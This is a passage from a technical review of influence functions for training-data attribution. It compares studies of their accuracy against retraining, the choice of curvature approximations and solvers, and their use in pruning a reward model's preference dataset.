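For larger networks, Basu and colleagues used LiSSA. They chose one test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images. The Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay are listed below, roughly from the shallowest network to the deepest. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs.

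| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each number comes from one test image and 40 deletions. Even if the 40 pairs of values were unrelated, the Spearman correlation would lie outside ±0.31 about one time in twenty. The table can't show that VGG13 does better than VGG14 on MNIST, but the drop from the small network to ResNet-50 is too large to be chance. Weight decay affected the correlation less consistently than it did on Iris. Training without it lowered the correlation from 0.51 to 0.12 for LeNet on MNIST but raised it from 0.42 to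 0.69 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The scores were also less reliable away from the top of the ranking. When Basu and colleagues repeated the test on the small network with 100 training images around the 30th percentile of the scores, the correlations fell sharply. This matters more to a curator who deletes a third of the data than to one who deletes only the worst few pairs.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, all correlations were below 0.15, but the measurement was unreliable. Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without deleting anything. The loss fell by 0.679 on one of their two test images and rose by 0.066 on the other. Deleting one image in 1.2 million would hardly stand out against changes of that size, so even perfect scores would have correlated poorly with the measured changes.

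Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argue that test design may explain much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attribute Basu and colleagues' different result to a lack of repeated runs and statistical tests.

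However, their design also differs in that they computed influence only for the last layer's weights and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer is a logistic regression on fixed inputs, and its loss is convex. Adding hidden layers changes those inputs but leaves the loss convex, so this test could easily miss errors that come from the shape of the whole network's loss. It shows that last-layer scores can stay accurate as a small network grows, but it is weaker evidence about scores for all the weights, or for a LoRA adapter spread over many layers.

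Epifano and colleagues also criticise the use of Spearman correlation. They show two networks that each have a correlation of about 0.85. One network's predictions are close to the measured changes after rescaling, while the other's are far off. A rank correlation can therefore make a method look more accurate than it is, but that doesn't explain why the correlations for deep networks are low.

Their objection to the retraining procedure is stronger. During retraining, the test loss moved smoothly to its new value on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network left the minimum where it had started. Any change measured after the jump partly reflects that move.

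The two groups' results largely agree on larger networks. Epifano and colleagues ran ten repeats with a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13, and found a significant correlation only for the small network on MNIST. They conclude that flawed tests give no evidence that the scores are inaccurate, but such tests don't support the scores' accuracy either, so the reply offers little reassurance to a curator with a large model.

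### Five parts of the mismatch

Bae and colleagues measured where the disagreement between full retraining and the influence estimate comes from. They placed four intermediate models between the two, changed one thing at each of the five steps, and measured how far the network's outputs moved each time.

The *warm-start gap* is the difference between training from scratch without an example and continuing from the trained weights without it. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and two training examples with losses (a + b − 2)² and (a − 2)². Training on both gives a = 2 and b = 0, with zero loss. Deleting the second example and continuing training changes nothing, because the remaining loss is already zero. But gradient descent restarted from a = b = 0 moves both weights equally and stops at a = b = 1. The deleted example's gradient is zero at the trained weights, so its influence score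 is zero for any validation loss. This matches the effect of continued training but not of training from scratch.

This can happen whenever a model has more weights than its data can determine, as with an adapter that has 1.2 million weights and is trained on 8,500 preference pairs. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias retrained from the original checkpoint, so their results include this gap. It may be smaller for an adapter than for a network trained from random weights, since both runs start from the same capable language model, but Bae and colleagues didn't test adapters.

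The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.

The *non-convergence gap*, which affected the ImageNet test, arises if training stopped before the loss reached its minimum. Retraining then keeps improving the model on all the data, so the measured change mixes this improvement with the effect of the deletion.

The *linearisation error* comes from replacing the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one. The *solver error* is the difference between the exact solution of that simplified problem and the vector the solver returns.

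Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each model. They used LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The table gives the average distances between the network's outputs for four of their models. Distances can't be compared across rows because the models have different outputs.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
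| Fully connected network, images of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The solver accounted for 2.1% of the sum of the five parts for the transformer, 0.7% for the autoencoder, 0.2% for the clothing network and about 0.01% for ResNet-20. The transformer's share was the largest of any neural network tested with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The share was about 9% for a small regression network tested with the full Hessian instead, although that estimate varied widely between deletions. For logistic regression, all five parts were zero to three decimal places.

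These shares don't apply to every solver. Bae and colleagues ran LiSSA five times, for 5,000 or 10,000 steps each time, with a scale they had tuned to make it converge. A conjugate-gradient run that stops after a few dozen steps, or draws 20 new pairs for every product, could have a much larger error.

### The proximal Bregman response function

If the first three gaps cause most of the mismatch, the scores may still be accurate predictions of something other than retraining. Bae and colleagues define that quantity as the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θˢ for the trained weights, whether or not training had converged. For deleting example z, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

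(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The term Dᵢ, a Bregman divergence, replaces the training loss on example i. In a reward model, let u be the reward difference for pair i under the new weights, uˢ the difference under the trained weights, and ℓ(u) = −log σ(u) the loss as before. Then

Dᵢ = ℓ(u) − ℓ(uˢ) − ℓ′(uˢ)(u − uˢ).

This is zero when u = uˢ and positive otherwise, so it penalises any change in the model's prediction. It has the same effect as replacing the human label with the model's own probability. If the model gives the chosen answer a reward 2 higher than the other, the new label is 88% for the chosen answer and 12% for the other.

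Without the middle term, the trained weights would already minimise this objective, even if training had stopped early. More training therefore brings no general improvement that could obscure the effect of deleting z. The middle term lowers the objective when the model fits z less well. The PBRF thus describes how the current model would change if it fit z somewhat less well while its other predictions and its weights stayed nearly the same.

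Influence scores agree with the PBRF much better than with retraining. For five networks on MNIST, the Spearman correlations of influence scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 with full retraining, from −0.51 to 0.58 with continued training, and from 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF. The choice of examples may explain part of the poor agreement with retraining. Bae and colleagues deleted random images, most of which have effects too small to measure reliably, whereas Koh and Liang tested the most influential ones.

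LeNet had the lowest correlation with the PBRF, 0.52, although its linearisation and solver errors were both 0.001 or less. These errors are small compared with the other gaps, but may not be small compared with the effect of deleting one image out of about 6,000. A small solver share therefore doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, even when the ranking is judged against the PBRF.

Bae and colleagues also tested a simple correction for non-convergence. They continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and used the difference between the two results. The Spearman correlation with influence scores rose from −0.14 to 0.53 for a small network on MNIST, and from 0.24 to 0.52 on the clothing images. Tests that rely on continued training should therefore include a control run with all the data.

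They argue that many uses don't require an accurate prediction of retraining. To show this, they assigned random labels to 10% of the digits in an MNIST subset and ranked all the images by self-influence, which measures how much removing an example changes the loss on that example. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Koh and Liang had obtained a similar result on 4,147 emails after flipping a tenth of the spam labels. Checking the emails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset faster than checking those with the highest training loss first.

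These tests support using influence to choose which labels a person should review, but they give less support for deleting pairs without review. Self-influence measures how unusual an example is and needs no validation set, while a curator's score predicts an example's effect on trusted pairs. The errors in these tests were also random and usually obvious to a person, unlike many disagreements about which of two answers is better.

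### Deleting many examples at once

Filtering a preference dataset removes groups of pairs. The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its pairs' influence scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested such predictions with regularised logistic regression on five datasets. For each dataset they formed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Some groups were random, and others contained examples that shared a feature or had similar gradients. They also grouped examples with strongly positive or strongly negative scores, which is how a curator would choose what to delete.

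The Spearman correlations between predicted and actual effects were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small. They were too small because the formula uses the Hessian of the full dataset, although the deleted examples no longer constrain the parameters. Koh and colleagues got much closer to the actual effects with a single Newton step, which uses the Hessian of the remaining data.

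The error is largest when a group supplies most of the curvature in some direction. Suppose a group of near-duplicates provides 90% of the curvature along its own gradient. Deleting the group leaves a tenth of that curvature, so the formula predicts only a tenth of the true shift. For a mixed group that provides 10% of the curvature, it predicts 90% of the true shift. If the predicted effects are 0.01 for the near-duplicates and 0.02 for the mixed group, the true effects are about 0.1 and 0.022, and the ranking is reversed. Koh and colleagues prove that predicted and true effects need not be highly correlated in general, so the high correlations they observed depend on properties of real datasets.

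The predictions were not consistently too small for groups whose removal should *lower* the test loss, the groups a curator wants to find. One likely reason is the shape of the loss. If a test pair has a reward difference of −2, its loss is 2.13. If deleting a group raises the difference to 1, the loss falls by 1.81, to 0.31. A straight line with the initial slope would predict a fall of 2.64, which would make the loss negative. This overestimate counteracts the underestimate from curvature, so a curator can't correct the predicted benefit just by scaling it up.

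These results are for convex models. In a preliminary test of group deletion with ResNet-18, Basu and colleagues found correlations between 0.01 and 0.21 on MNIST and between 0.01 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100. In Bae and colleagues' experiments with a fully connected network, the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more data, and the warm-start gap also grew. The nearly zero linearisation errors in the table above are for single deletions, so they are weak evidence of how large the error would be after removing a tenth of a preference dataset.

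### Random variation between training runs

Larger groups do have the advantage that their effects are easier to measure. Suppose that a reward model's validation loss has a standard deviation of 0.005 between training runs, and that deleting one pair lowers the average loss by 0.0001. To detect this difference at two standard errors, a researcher would need 20,000 runs with the pair and 20,000 without it. Deleting 850 such pairs might lower the loss by 0.085, which would be visible after one run of each kind.

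*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that the definition of influence should include the randomness of training. It treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models, and asks how deleting an example changes that distribution. Researchers usually look at the change in the mean, but deleting an example can also change the variance. In a small regression problem, deleting one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Deleting its neighbour shifted the average only modestly, but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A score for the mean alone would understate the importance of the second point. A curator who relied on such a score might delete preference pairs that seem safe to remove, and get a reward model that is less consistent between runs.

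They also offer an explanation of why influence functions work at all for networks with non-convex losses. Their starting point is unrolled differentiation, a method that follows how a small change in an example's weight would alter every step of one training run. Let r be the sensitivity of the weights to giving example z less weight. At each step with learning rate η and a batch of B examples, the update is

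r ← (I − ηH_batch) r + (η/B) ∇L(z, θ),

where the last term appears only if z is in the batch. If training stays near one minimum, this is essentially LiSSA's recursion with the training gradient in place of the validation gradient. On average, r then settles at H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)/n, which is the shift that the influence formula predicts for deleting z.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general version, in which influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long enough training, under assumptions that don't include convexity. This is a better justification for neural networks than the original derivation, but a reward model trained for only one or two passes may be far from the long-training limit. The result can then depend on when the model saw a pair and what it had already learned by that point, and the influence formula includes neither.

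### What a perfect solver would still get wrong

Solving the damped system exactly, using all the training data, would remove only a small part of the mismatch with retraining for the networks that Bae and colleagues tested. The scores would still describe a small adjustment to the trained reward model, not a new model trained from the original checkpoint.

More solver steps don't reduce the other gaps. Lower damping narrows only the proximity gap and can increase the linearisation error. Longer training of the reward model would narrow the non-convergence gap, but could make the model fit its wrong labels more closely.

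The error from group deletion is easier to reduce. Once the curator has chosen a set of pairs to delete, one more solve with the Hessian of the remaining pairs gives the Newton prediction for that set. Comparing five cut-offs would take five solves. This correction removed most of the error in Koh and colleagues' logistic regressions, but it can't be expected to do the same for a network that reaches a different minimum when retrained.

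Solver accuracy still matters, because a poor solution adds to the other errors and may rank the pairs incorrectly even by the PBRF. The most direct test of a deletion is to remove the highest-scoring pairs, retrain several times from the original checkpoint, and compare the resulting models with models retrained without the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

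## Controlled experiments on curvature error

Solving the linear system more accurately doesn't necessarily predict the effect of retraining better. Even the exact solution omits the warm-start gap and is inaccurate when many examples are deleted at once. Error in the inverse might be negligible compared with these errors, or it might partly cancel them. For example, damping can shrink a predicted parameter change that is too large for the quadratic approximation. To test whether a more accurate solution helps, researchers keep the trained model fixed, change only the curvature matrix or the solver, and compare each set of scores with the same independent measurement.

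### Five matrices for the same network

Hong and colleagues ran this test on networks small enough for them to compute the whole Hessian. Their dataset has 1,797 greyscale images of handwritten digits with 64 pixels each. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 of the images and used 179 others as queries. All networks had tanh activations, which make the loss non-convex and ensure that the Hessian differs from the Gauss-Newton matrix. They varied the length of training, the depth and the width one at a time, and computed influence scores from five matrices. Each matrix after the first adds one simplification to the one before it:

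1. the Hessian
2. the Gauss-Newton matrix, which drops the curvature of the network
3. the block Gauss-Newton matrix, which also drops interactions between layers
4. EK-FAC, which also approximates the eigenvectors within each layer
5. K-FAC, which also approximates the eigenvalues.

They then used the LDS to compare the scores with the results of retraining about 5,000 networks per setting. The LDS generally fell in the order of the list. It was highest for the Hessian, sometimes only slightly above the Gauss-Newton matrix, and lowest for K-FAC. Deeper networks had a lower LDS with every matrix, while width made little difference. Longer training raised the LDS and narrowed the differences between the five matrices, so using a more accurate matrix improved the LDS less when the network was near convergence.

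Hong and colleagues computed all the eigenvalues of each matrix instead of using conjugate gradient. They inverted the eigenvalues with an absolute value above 0.0001 and gave the remaining directions a weight of zero. They added no damping because it would have distorted the comparison between the matrices.

This truncated inverse treats directions of negative or zero curvature very differently from a conjugate-gradient solve. It gives a direction with eigenvalue −0.01 a weight of −100, whereas conjugate gradient can take very large steps in the wrong direction when the curvature is negative. It gives a completely flat direction a weight of zero, whereas damping of 0.0001 would give it a weight of 10,000, the largest of all. The results are therefore evidence about the choice of matrix, and only indirect evidence about a conjugate-gradient run that uses one of these matrices. The experiments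 used only one cut-off, 0.0001, so the ordering could depend on that value.

### Measuring the error of an inverse

To measure how far each approximation is from the Hessian's inverse, Hong and colleagues use the relative squared residual. Write Ĥ for the approximate matrix and v for the gradient of a training example. The error is the average over training examples of

‖HĤ⁻¹v − v‖² / ‖v‖².

A perfect inverse gives an error of 0, and a method that always returns the zero vector gives an error of 1.

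A curator could compute the same quantity, ‖Hx − g‖²/‖g‖², for a conjugate-gradient solution x and validation gradient g with one extra Hessian-vector product over the full training set. The solver's own residual isn't a substitute because it is computed with the damped matrix. If the solver has converged with damping λ, then Hx − g = −λx, so in a direction with eigenvalue m, a fraction (λ/(m + λ))² of the squared gradient remains as error. With damping of 0.01, that fraction is 0.0001 for an eigenvalue of 1, 0.25 for an eigenvalue of 0.01, and 0.98 for an eigenvalue of 0.0001. A fully converged solution can therefore have an error close to 1 if the validation gradient lies mostly in flat directions.

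The relative squared residual has two weaknesses as a guide to how well an approximation ranks training examples. It depends on scale, so doubling the exact solution gives an error of 1, the same as the zero vector, although the ranking doesn't change. It can also miss errors in flat directions. Suppose two directions have curvature 1 and 0.001, and the gradient is (1, 0.1). The exact solution is (1, 100). Replacing the 100 with 0 removes by far the largest entry, but the relative squared residual is only 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. A training example whose gradient lies along the second direction would then get a score of 0.

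### Small errors that cost a lot of accuracy

Hong and colleagues split the total increase in error and the total drop in LDS from the Hessian to K-FAC into four steps. The table gives each step's share for a network with eight layers of 16 units, after 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs of training.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
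|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5% | 71.6% | 2.6% | 19.4% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| Gauss-Newton to block Gauss-Newton | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 26.3% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| Block Gauss-Newton to EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2% | 17.6% | 58.1% | 24.0% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for only 3.5% of the error but 71.6% of the loss in LDS. (The paper gives the second figure in percentage points, but the four steps add up to 100%, so it is a share of the total loss, not a fall of 0.72 in the LDS.) The step from block Gauss-Newton to EK-FAC accounted for nearly 30% of the error but slightly improved the LDS, so the paper's conclusion that better approximations consistently give better scores has at least one exception.

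The same mismatch appears in other settings. In a four-layer network after 100 epochs, the Gauss-Newton substitution accounted for 0.17% of the error but 40% of the loss in LDS. In the eight-layer network after 1,000 epochs, dropping the interactions between layers accounted for 8% of the error but 47% of the loss. This may be because the residual can miss errors in flat directions, as in the example above. Whatever the reason, a curator can't convert a residual into an expected LDS. Halving the residual may improve LDS a lot or hardly at all, depending on the directions of the remaining error.

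The 10-epoch result is also uncertain because it combines the deepest network with the shortest training, where the intervals around the LDS estimates remain wide. The shares don't show the size of the total loss either, and a large share of a small loss may have no practical effect.

If the result holds, it matters for reward models, which developers often train for only one or two passes over the data. Hong and colleagues found that the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix drops was large early in training and shrank later. But a reward model starts from a capable language model instead of random weights, so its first passes may not resemble the first 10 epochs of a digit classifier. Switching to the Hessian also brings back negative curvature, and the damping that conjugate gradient then needs can remove the information the Hessian was supposed to add.

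Dropping the interactions between layers did more damage in deep networks, at least by measures of curvature. Hong and colleagues found that the share of the Gauss-Newton matrix outside the single-layer blocks grew strongly with depth. Conjugate gradient keeps these interactions because each product uses the whole matrix. This is a reason to use it on an adapter spread over dozens of layers, provided the solver runs long enough for the interactions to affect the answer.

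The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC, which approximates the eigenvalues, was usually the largest source of error and caused between 18% and 46% of the loss in LDS in every setting of training length, depth and width. The eigenvectors, which EK-FAC and K-FAC share, became less accurate as the networks grew deeper, and the eigenvalue correction can't fix that.

### Keeping the matrix and improving the solver

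Other researchers kept the damped Gauss-Newton matrix as the target and tested how well different methods apply its inverse. Klochkov and Liu ran LiSSA with the settings they had derived for convergence and compared its scores with the PBRF, the current model's response to a slight change in one example's weight. For two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, they chose 25 ImageNet training images at random and computed the influence of each on 500 test images.

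Agreement between the LiSSA scores and the PBRF varied between training images. For some images the two matched closely, for others both were too close to zero to compare, and for a third group both were large but disagreed. Klochkov and Liu suggest that in this third group, the fine-tuning used to compute the PBRF had moved the weights too far for a quadratic approximation to hold. If so, a better solver wouldn't have helped.

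The good matches are weaker evidence of convergence than they look. To compute the PBRF, Klochkov and Liu fine-tuned the model with the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps as LiSSA. As long as the quadratic approximation holds, the two procedures follow nearly the same path, so they can agree even if both stop before converging. Klochkov and Liu also list a batch size of 5 images for ResNet-50, but their formula gives about 87 from the eigenvalue estimates in the same table. If 5 is not a misprint, sampling error may explain some of the mismatches for that network.

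Grosse and colleagues also used the PBRF as their reference when they compared EK-FAC with LiSSA on smaller models. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and computed the inverse products orders of magnitude faster. This supports using EK-FAC in place of a slow solver, but it doesn't show that EK-FAC's assumptions are harmless, because LiSSA's scores also contain an error if its steps or batches are too small.

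ASTRA allows a more direct test of whether solver accuracy affects the LDS, because it starts from EK-FAC's answer and corrects it over a few hundred steps towards the solution for the full damped Gauss-Newton matrix. Wang and colleagues report that more accurate solutions can raise the LDS significantly. ASTRA reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged the scores from several models trained with different random seeds.

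The largest gain they highlight is for a convolutional network, where EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.25 and ASTRA, averaged over several models, had 0.6. They describe only the ASTRA score as an average, so part of the difference may come from the averaging. Averaging also helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC, plausibly because it removes errors that vary from one trained model to the next, but not errors from EK-FAC's assumptions, which are the same for every model. The gain for the convolutional network also makes sense because EK-FAC needs additional assumptions for that kind of network.

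These results fit those of Hong and colleagues. ASTRA removes the last three simplifications in their list and keeps the Gauss-Newton substitution. Solving the damped Gauss-Newton system to convergence with conjugate gradients would remove the same three, so it should bring similar gains, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

Accuracy can matter less when the task is to find mislabelled data. Hong and colleagues cite *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, in which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) study the errors of LiSSA and EK-FAC with a focus on this task. A solver error matters here only if it moves mislabelled examples out of the part of the ranking that someone checks, so a method can find most of these examples and still poorly predict the effect of deleting them.

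### Grammar and facts in GPT-2-type models

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on much larger networks. They trained GPT-2-type language models with 125 million or 356 million parameters on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Retraining thousands of such models would take far too much compute, so they instead checked whether the highest-scoring training sentences had a property that the model needed for its answer.

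One property is the use of reflexive pronouns. A model that has learned it should prefer "the boy hurt himself" to "the boy hurt herself". The test had three steps:

1. They removed the sentences with reflexive pronouns from the training data, then trained one model on the full data and another on the reduced data.
2. They kept only the test pairs that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences probably taught the first model the answer.
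3. They scored a sample of 5 million training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct test sentence than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

They repeated this for three other grammatical phenomena and for facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. Removing the data clearly reduced grammatical accuracy. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on reflexive pronouns fell from 75.0% to 49.9%, or chance level. Facts were harder to isolate. With a Wikipedia corpus, among facts with enough support in the corpus, the share that the model knew fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

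They compared three methods. Gradient similarity uses no curvature. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues developed for tracing facts to pretraining data, estimates curvature from products of gradients computed with the actual training labels. It also mixes in the gradients of the test sentences to reduce the weight of directions that dominate them. K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it is the closest of the three to the curvature in the influence formula. The table gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

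| Phenomenon | Correct and incorrect example | Test pairs | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / herself | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
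| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena. On facts, TrackStar did best and K-FAC came close, but the shares were low, at most 35% for the general corpus and 26% for Wikipedia. On word order in questions, gradient similarity found more than twice as many relevant sentences as TrackStar, although Sindlinger and colleagues call it consistently the weakest method. Gradient similarity uses no curvature, so a poorly chosen curvature approximation can do worse than none. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain because only 33 test pairs covered words that need a negation, and each model was trained with a single random seed.

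For reflexive pronouns, all of the top ten sentences retrieved by BM25, a keyword search, had the property, compared with 30.3% for K-FAC. This is expected because Sindlinger and colleagues had identified these sentences by their word forms, which a keyword search matches directly. BM25 equalled the best influence method on word order in questions but did worse on the other phenomena and on facts.

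A sentence without the property can still be a correct result. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". When Sindlinger and colleagues examined K-FAC's top ten sentences for the grammatical phenomena, most of those without the full property contained related constructions. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. The low shares may partly reflect how models learn facts, not just the quality of the scores.

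### The disputed value of eigenvalue correction

The two studies seem to conflict on whether EK-FAC improves on K-FAC. EK-FAC was clearly better in the small digit networks, but Sindlinger and colleagues write that in their experience it does not clearly improve attribution, and they used plain K-FAC for their main results.

They tested the correction on a reduced sample of 500,000 sentences per phenomenon. When both methods processed the gradients in the same way, an average of 56.1% of EK-FAC's top ten sentences were relevant across the four grammatical phenomena, compared with 55.9% of K-FAC's. With a tenth of the damping, the figures were 55.4% and 55.0%. The two methods also ranked sentences in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 in a check with 16 test pairs per phenomenon.

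The designs differ in several ways that could produce this result without any contradiction. The most important difference is how they measure success. The LDS compares predicted and measured losses for random halves of the training data, so the size of every example's score matters. The share of relevant sentences in the top ten depends only on which sentences rank there, and replacing one relevant sentence with another doesn't change it. Sindlinger and colleagues also tried a version of the method that left the training gradients uncompressed and approximated each test gradient by a low-rank matrix. Its rank correlations with the other versions were only between 0.20 and 0.75, yet its share of relevant sentences was at most 6 percentage points below the best version's. A method can therefore reorder the relevant sentences substantially with little effect on this measure.

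That can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings of EK-FAC and K-FAC were themselves almost identical, so the correction did change less in the language models than in the digit networks. One likely reason is how the scores were computed. Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients and then normalised them to the same length after applying the curvature, so each score is a cosine. If K-FAC makes all the scores of one training example too large by the same factor, this normalisation removes the error. In the LDS, the error would remain and affect the prediction for every subset that contains the example.

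Normalisation can also discard information or add distortions. In a reward model, a flipped label often produces a much larger gradient than a correct one, and cosine similarity removes that difference. In the tests on facts, 22% of the top ten sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

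Damping may also contribute. Hong and colleagues used none, while Sindlinger and colleagues set it to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. A few very large eigenvalues can raise the mean far above most eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue is 100 and 999 others are 0.01, the mean is about 0.11 and the damping is 0.011. If K-FAC then estimates one of the small eigenvalues as 0.02, its weight in the undamped inverse falls by half, from 100 to 50. With damping, the weight falls by a third, from 48 to 32. Damping therefore reduces the effect of the error that EK-FAC corrects. It is probably not the main reason, though, because the gain from the correction was still tiny with a tenth of the damping.

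Finally, an eight-layer network with 16 units per layer has little in common with GPT-2, and Hong and colleagues caution that their ordering may not transfer to larger models or to transformers. The errors in K-FAC's eigenvalues may be smaller in the language models. Neither study can settle this, because the language models are too large for anyone to compute the true blocks of the Gauss-Newton matrix and compare their eigenvalues with K-FAC's.

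The studies make different comparisons when testing whether curvature helps. Sindlinger and colleagues cite the digit experiments as evidence that K-FAC and EK-FAC have a lower error than the identity matrix (gradient similarity), but the ranking that Hong and colleagues report runs from the Hessian to K-FAC and doesn't include that baseline. The language-model study includes gradient similarity but has no method more accurate than EK-FAC. Together, the studies suggest that K-FAC improves on gradient similarity and that better matrices improve on K-FAC, although the evidence for each improvement comes from very different models and measures.

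TrackStar's success on facts doesn't contradict this. Its advantage may come from giving less weight to gradient directions that the test sentences share. These sentences all use fixed templates, such as "X was born in Y", so their gradients probably have much in common that isn't specific to any one fact. Reducing the weight of that shared part changes what the scores measure, which is a different improvement from computing the inverse Hessian more accurately.

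The language models are closer to a reward model in size and architecture, but the LDS in the digit experiments is more relevant to pruning preference data because it measures how the loss changes when training data are removed. The digit experiments and ASTRA's results give good reason to expect that a better inverse improves predictions of that change. They don't show how many conjugate-gradient steps are enough, since none of the experiments compared short and long runs by their agreement with retraining.

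## Pruning a preference dataset with conjugate-gradient scores

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used conjugate-gradient scores to prune a reward model's preference data. They presented the work at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop on learning from unreliable data.

### Summaries without the posts

The pairs come from TL;DR, a dataset of 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Labellers read a Reddit post and chose the better of two short summaries. (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias mistakenly call the posts news articles.) To save compute, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the posts and kept only pairs in which at least one summary had 24 tokens or fewer, which left about 8,500 pairs.

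Removing the posts changes the task, because Stiennon and colleagues judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can't read the post. In one of their examples, a man asks for tips for a first date at the beach, and the summary mentions cycling there. A labeller can check that the post mentions cycling, but a reward model given only the summary can't distinguish a true detail from an invented one. It has to rely on features of the summary, such as fluency and length.

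Some of the pairs with harmful scores may therefore have correct labels. Suppose a labeller rejected a fluent summary because it contradicted the post. Without the post, that label looks like an error, and the pair conflicts with all the pairs in which the more fluent summary won. Deleting the pair might improve accuracy on test pairs that also lack their posts, but it would remove useful training data for a reward model that is given the posts.

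The dataset probably contains many wrong labels. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and labellers made errors independently, each labeller would pick the better summary about 83% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72), and about one label in six would be wrong.

When Stiennon and colleagues tried to filter their data, the reward model's accuracy generally fell. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth keeping. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. Labels that are right 60% of the time still push the model in the right direction on average. Influence scores can improve on this kind of filtering only if they find pairs that do net harm, not just pairs with doubtful labels.

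### From 100 validation pairs to one ranking

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias started from the language model LLaMA-3.2-1B and added a rank-8 LoRA adapter to its attention layers. They trained the adapter for three passes over the data with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Then they computed the scores and pruned the data as follows:

1. They drew 100 validation pairs at random.
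2. For each one, they ran conjugate gradient from zero with damping of 0.01, using a new batch of 20 training pairs for every Hessian-vector product.
3. They scored every training pair against each of the 100 solutions and took the mean.
4. They deleted a chosen percentage of the pairs with the most positive mean scores and retrained from the original checkpoint with the same settings.
5. They measured accuracy on 1,000 test pairs that they hadn't used for the scores.

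For comparison, they also deleted pairs at random and by gradient similarity.

Drawing a new batch at every step breaks conjugacy, so the solver doesn't in general approach the converged score. The paper also claims that damping of 0.01 guarantees a positive definite matrix, but an adapter's Hessian can have negative curvature too strong for that damping to offset. A batch of 20 pairs can have negative curvature where the full dataset has none, and the published algorithm doesn't check for negative curvature before taking a step.

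Taking the mean over 100 solves can make this worse, because negative curvature can make a single step extremely long. Suppose all the gradients are about equally long, and one solve's first step is 500 times as long as its gradient, while the other 99 steps are each as long as their gradients. The validation pair for that one solve then has about five times the weight of the other 99 together. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias don't report how much the 100 solutions varied in length.

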